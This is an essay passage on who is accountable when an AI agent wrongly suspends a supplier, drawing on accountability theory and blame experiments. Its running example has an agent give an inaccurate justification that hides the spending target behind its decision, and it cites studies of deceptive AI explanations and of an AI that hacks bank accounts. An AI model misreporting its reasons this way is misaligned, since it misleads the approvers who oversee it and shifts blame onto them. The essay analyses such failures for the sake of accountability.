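### Whether reasons help people win

The case for giving people reasons assumes that they can use those reasons to get wrong decisions changed. Experiments that test this are hard to find. Asking people whether they felt fairly treated would not settle it, since even empty explanations satisfied the participants in Shymanski and colleagues' experiment. The court cases don't settle it either, because the challengers had lawyers and were willing to spend years on a dispute.

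A proper test would give participants a mix of right and wrong decisions, with or without reasons, and let them appeal to someone who didn't know which decisions were wrong. As with approvals, the useful measure would be a difference, in this case between how often participants got wrong decisions reversed and how often they got right ones reversed.

The test would also have to count the people who never appealed. Suppose a company wrongly suspends 100 suppliers. If it gives no reasons, 50 appeal and 20 win. If it gives reasons, 30 appeal and 18 win. The success rate rises from 40% to 60%, but two fewer suppliers are paid. This could happen if a convincing justification persuaded some suppliers that the company was right. In a study by Danry and colleagues, explanations from a deceptive AI similarly made people more likely to accept false verdicts.

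The supplier can resist such a justification better than most people can, because it knows what it delivered. A job applicant who reads that other candidates had "more relevant experience" can't check the claim without seeing their applications. Reasons probably help challengers most when they concern facts the challengers know better than the company does.

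## Deciding who is responsible

If the supplier turns out to be right, the company can pay its invoices the same day, but deciding who is responsible for the suspension will take longer. The manager's name is on the approval, but the manager did not set the spending target, choose the agent or train it.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability much as Nguyen and colleagues do, as an actor explaining its conduct to a forum that can question and judge it. In his definition, the actor may also face consequences. For instance, the company's board could make the finance director explain the spending target and then take away the director's control over the agent's instructions. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but work on algorithms typically uses his definition too, according to *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021).

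Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential to accountability, because without it the actor is only providing information. Openness isn't enough, since it's possible that no particular body will ever examine what an organisation publishes. So a company that files every justification hasn't made anyone accountable until someone with the power to act on the files reads them.

### Why the agent cannot answer alone

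An agent can do some of what Bovens expects of an actor. It can write a justification and, while its session is open, answer questions about it. But the actors in his definition are people and organisations, which have something to lose. The company could rewrite the agent's instructions or stop using it, and either might prevent another bad suspension, but neither would penalise the agent. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, cite the argument that punishing an AI system is meaningless because it can neither suffer nor bear guilt.

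A person or organisation has to take responsibility for the agent's account. If a company tells a supplier that its agent found duplicate invoices, the company has to defend that claim and pay if it is false. Like a memo from a junior employee, the agent's justification is evidence of how the decision was made, but the company has to answer for it.

### Cause, duty to answer and blame

Investigators need to separate three questions: what caused the suspension, who must answer for it, and who deserves blame. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who similarly separates establishing facts and causes from judging conduct and the reasons given for it.

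The director's target, the manager's approval and the way the developer trained the model may each have helped cause the suspension. But causing harm isn't enough for blame, as Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Someone who turns on a light and electrocutes a neighbour through a freak fault has caused the injury, but isn't to blame because they could not have known it would happen.

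The duty to answer for an action usually comes with a role. The head of accounts may have to explain the suspension to the board despite having been on holiday that week, and the board may conclude that the head of accounts did nothing wrong.

Deciding who should answer for a decision is hard when many people contributed to it, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He describes four options for a forum: it can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each person for their own contribution. A supplier can hold the whole company to account and demand payment without knowing of the finance director. Bovens considers holding each person to account for their own contribution the fairest option when punishment is at stake. It also needs the most evidence, so the company's records matter most for this option.

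### Four candidates for one suspension

Suppose investigators find that the supplier did not bill twice, and that the agent looked for payments to hold back because spending was over the month's target. An accurate justification might have read "three invoices match earlier ones, and spending is over this month's target". The table compares the file with that justification and the file with the one the agent wrote.

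| Candidate | File with the accurate reason | File with "three invoices duplicate earlier ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Manager who approved | Knew that the target was involved and approved anyway | Approved a claim about duplicates without checking it |
| Finance director who set the target | Has to explain the target | Does not appear |
| Company that deployed the agent | Let a spending target influence decisions about suppliers | Had a sensible procedure that one manager followed badly |
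| Developer of the agent | Built an agent that followed a poor instruction and reported it | Built an agent that misread some invoices |

The accurate reason would not necessarily help the manager, because anyone who approved after reading it would share responsibility for withholding money to meet a target. If the file gives the inaccurate reason, the manager's fault is smaller, a failure to check for repeat orders, but nobody else in the file seems to have done anything wrong. Investigators who looked no further than the file would put most of the responsibility on the manager.

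The finance director could fairly object that keeping spending under a target doesn't mean suspending honest suppliers. To judge this, investigators need the exact wording of the instruction and some evidence of what the director could have foreseen, which earlier justifications can supply. If five previous requests had mentioned the target and the director had received copies, the director could hardly claim to be surprised by the sixth. If the agent never mentioned the target, the director can truthfully say that the files contained no warning.

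A justification reveals much less about the company's choices. The company let someone add a spending target to the agent's instructions without telling the managers who approved the agent's requests, and it decided how many requests each manager would handle. Investigators would find these facts in the instructions, the approval rules and the staff rota.

One bad suspension is weak evidence against the developer, since any model makes mistakes. Similar failures at other companies would be stronger evidence if each company had recorded which version of the model it used. Once investigators discover the target, the inaccurate justification shows that the agent left out an instruction that mattered. The developer might then have to explain why its model does this, unless the company had told the agent not to mention spending.

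### What the manager was in a position to know

Baum and colleagues make the best case for giving approvers reasons. They start from the view that someone should be responsible when an AI-supported decision wrongs a person. The prospect of blame makes decision-makers more careful, and the victim should have somebody who can admit the wrong and make amends. Developers and buyers often can't foresee a particular bad output, even from a well-tested system, so the best candidate for responsibility is often a person who makes the final decision after seeing the system's recommendation.

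Such a person is directly responsible only for what they can know they are doing. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with Herbert, a human resources manager who rejects a Black applicant called April on a hiring system's recommendation. The system has marked her down because of her race and gender, but an independent body has accredited it, so Herbert has good reason to trust it. He knows he is rejecting April but cannot know he is discriminating against her, so on this view he is directly responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination.

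An explanation could change that. If Herbert learned that April's university, hobbies and postcode had counted heavily against her, he might recognise that the university was historically Black and the neighbourhood mainly Black. He could then compare her with similar candidates to check for racial bias, and he would be responsible if he ignored the warning.

Reasons also matter when nobody suspects bias. Suppose Herbert puts April among his top three candidates and the system does not. The system may have left her out because people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, or it may be malfunctioning. Without its reasons, Herbert can't tell whether he or the system is wrong, so either choice would be arbitrary.

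The argument depends on the explanations being faithful. Baum and colleagues want explanations based on information that really contributed to the recommendation, and they explicitly exclude confabulations. They allow an explanation to be simplified, but not to leave out a factor as important as the spending target.

By this standard, the manager was in a position to know that they were suspending a supplier on suspicion of double billing, but not that they were helping the director to meet a target, so they are not directly responsible for helping the director. However, an outsider could easily conclude from the file that they are, because it contains a reason and an approval, as it would if the manager had been properly informed.

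The argument also counts against filing justifications without showing them to approvers, unless the company gives approvers the important facts another way, because a manager can't become responsible for facts recorded only in a document they weren't shown. Baum and colleagues accept that someone taking over from a self-driving car may have too little time for an explanation to help. They accept that it may then be better to have no human decision-maker, even if nobody is directly responsible.

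### Blame for the nearest person

Putting a human in charge of the final decision can also make that person a scapegoat. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technology and the people behind it, because the operator takes the blame for something they barely controlled.

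One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to "human error" in a front-page headline.

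Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But their instruments had misled them, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filter that set off the chain of failures. A log of the operators' actions would show only that they turned off the pumps that could have cooled the reactor. To judge them fairly, an investigator also needs to know what the control panel showed them. The manager who approved the suspension relied on five words much as the operators relied on their control panel.

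Lima and colleagues argue that explanations could make this worse because people blame others partly for the reasons they act on, so a system that gives reasons may itself seem to blame. The developer also controls what the explanations contain and could use them to draw attention away from its own decisions. The organisations and staff who use the system may take on some of the developer's responsibility because they are closest to the harm.

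Even the person affected may appear to be at fault. The company never asked the supplier for delivery numbers, and the company's agent could have looked them up. But if the company told the supplier that it would have paid invoices with those numbers on them, a reader might think the supplier was to blame for the suspension.

Both arguments can be right, because Baum and colleagues discuss who is actually responsible, while Lima and colleagues are mainly concerned with who will seem responsible. An explanation could give a manager the knowledge that responsibility requires and still lead other people to overlook the developer. The 2022 paper offers no new data on how often this would happen.

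### Experiments on explanations and blame

A year later, three of the same researchers tested part of this argument in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, 209 people read about a firm whose AI system rejected a software developer called Taylor. The system gave no reason, or gave as its reason either her lack of experience or the fact that she was a woman. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the firm deserved.

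The ordinary reason had no detectable effect on how much participants blamed the developer, the firm or the AI. The discriminatory reason increased blame for the developer and the firm, but not for the AI. The version participants read accounted for about 17% of the variation in blame for the developer, 8% for the firm and 1% for the AI. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated the developer's and the firm's duty to ensure a correct decision at about 4, and the AI's at 2.7.

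In the second study, 406 participants judged a case in which a hospital's AI system wrongly classed a woman with heart attack symptoms as non-critical. A discriminatory reason again increased blame for the developer. Blame for the hospital depended more on whether the patient died.

The effect of an explanation depended on whether the reason was objectionable. These results don't support the worry that a system will attract blame merely by giving reasons, or the hope that any explanation will lead people to the humans responsible. A justification that disclosed a spending target might therefore direct attention to the people behind the agent, while one about duplicate invoices would not. That is an inference, because the scenarios gave participants no sign that a stated reason might be false. An earlier study that Lima and colleagues cite found that people blamed a machine's users less when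 it explained its mistake, so the effect may vary with the situation.

Another set of experiments is relevant to the finance director. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had about 160 people each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI system stole money by hacking bank accounts, then rate blame from 0 to 100.

| What happened before the theft | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
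|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decided for itself to seek money, and chose to hack | 49 | 73 |

People blamed a user who set only the goal far less than one who also specified the method, and hardly more than one who set neither. They might judge the director similarly. "Keep spending under the target" sets a goal, while "hold back payments when we are over" also gives the method. The agent's justification can't establish which instruction the director gave, so the company has to keep the original instruction.

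Participants also blamed the user less when the story included more parties. In one version, the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants gave the user lower ratings, even though the user had now also left the AI unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In another version, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for a user who had set only the goal fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing.

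An investigator who lists every system and supplier involved may make the director look less responsible without learning anything new about what the director did. The investigator can guard against this by assessing each person's conduct separately before comparing one person's with another's.

Hacking a bank is a more dramatic offence than suspending a supplier, and the participants were judging short fictional stories. More importantly, neither study included anyone who approved the AI's action, so the results can't show how much blame an inaccurate justification would shift from a director to a manager. Researchers could test this by giving mock investigators the same file with an accurate justification, an inaccurate one or none, and asking them to rate each person's responsibility.

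### Recording the conditions of approval

A fairer file would describe the circumstances in which the manager approved the request. Lima and colleagues recommended a broad version of this in 2022, based on Cobbe and colleagues' proposal for *reviewability*. Reviewability requires an organisation to record relevant information at every stage, from the decision to commission a system, through its development and use, to any later investigation. For an approval, the most relevant facts are what the approver saw, how long they had and what else they could have done.

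The company should keep the exact screen the manager saw, including any documents they could open from it. The flight recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues propose would already store the prompt. It should also be possible to work out what the screen omitted, such as the instruction about spending.

How long the manager had to review the requests matters more than how long they took. Suppose they had two hours for 60 requests, or two minutes each, and matching invoices to deliveries takes ten minutes per request. Checking every request properly would have taken ten hours. If the log recorded only that the manager approved a request after 90 seconds, the manager would seem careless. If it also recorded the length of the queue and the deadline, investigators would look to whoever planned the work.

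The record should also show whether the manager could open the warehouse's files, ask the supplier a question, postpone the decision or pass it to someone else. Investigators also need to know whether the manager's bonus depended on clearing the queue, because an approval is poor evidence of agreement when every alternative would have got the manager into trouble.

This evidence can also count against the manager if it shows that they had an hour to spare and the delivery notes on the screen. But the company designs the screen, so it could make managers look better informed than they are. Attaching 40 documents to each request, for example, would suggest that the manager had everything they needed. A compulsory box saying "I have checked these invoices" would be worse, because a manager without time to check would have to make a false statement to get through the queue.

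Investigators can guard against this by showing other employees the same screen and giving them the same two minutes to decide, without telling them the outcome. If eight out of ten also approve the suspension, disciplining one manager will not solve the problem. That result would not be surprising, given how few of Anthropic's testers rejected an obviously dangerous command.

The main drawback is surveillance of the people who approve requests. A log detailed enough to clear a manager of blame is also detailed enough to rank managers by speed. If the company used it to pressure slow approvers, they would check less. If it punished quick ones, they might leave each request open for a minute while they did something else, and the recorded times would no longer be a good measure of checking. Eye-tracking or constant screen recording would intrude further and, as in the nurse-scheduling experiment,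 might not show whether someone had checked enough.

A company can avoid much of this by recording the system instead of the person. What was on the screen, the length of the queue, the deadline and the available options explain much about an approval without revealing much about the employee. The company could restrict access to individual decision times until someone disputes an action, let the manager see and comment on their own record, and delete that record when the complaint period ends. Average times for the whole team would still expose an impossible workload, and the company could correct it before a supplier complained.
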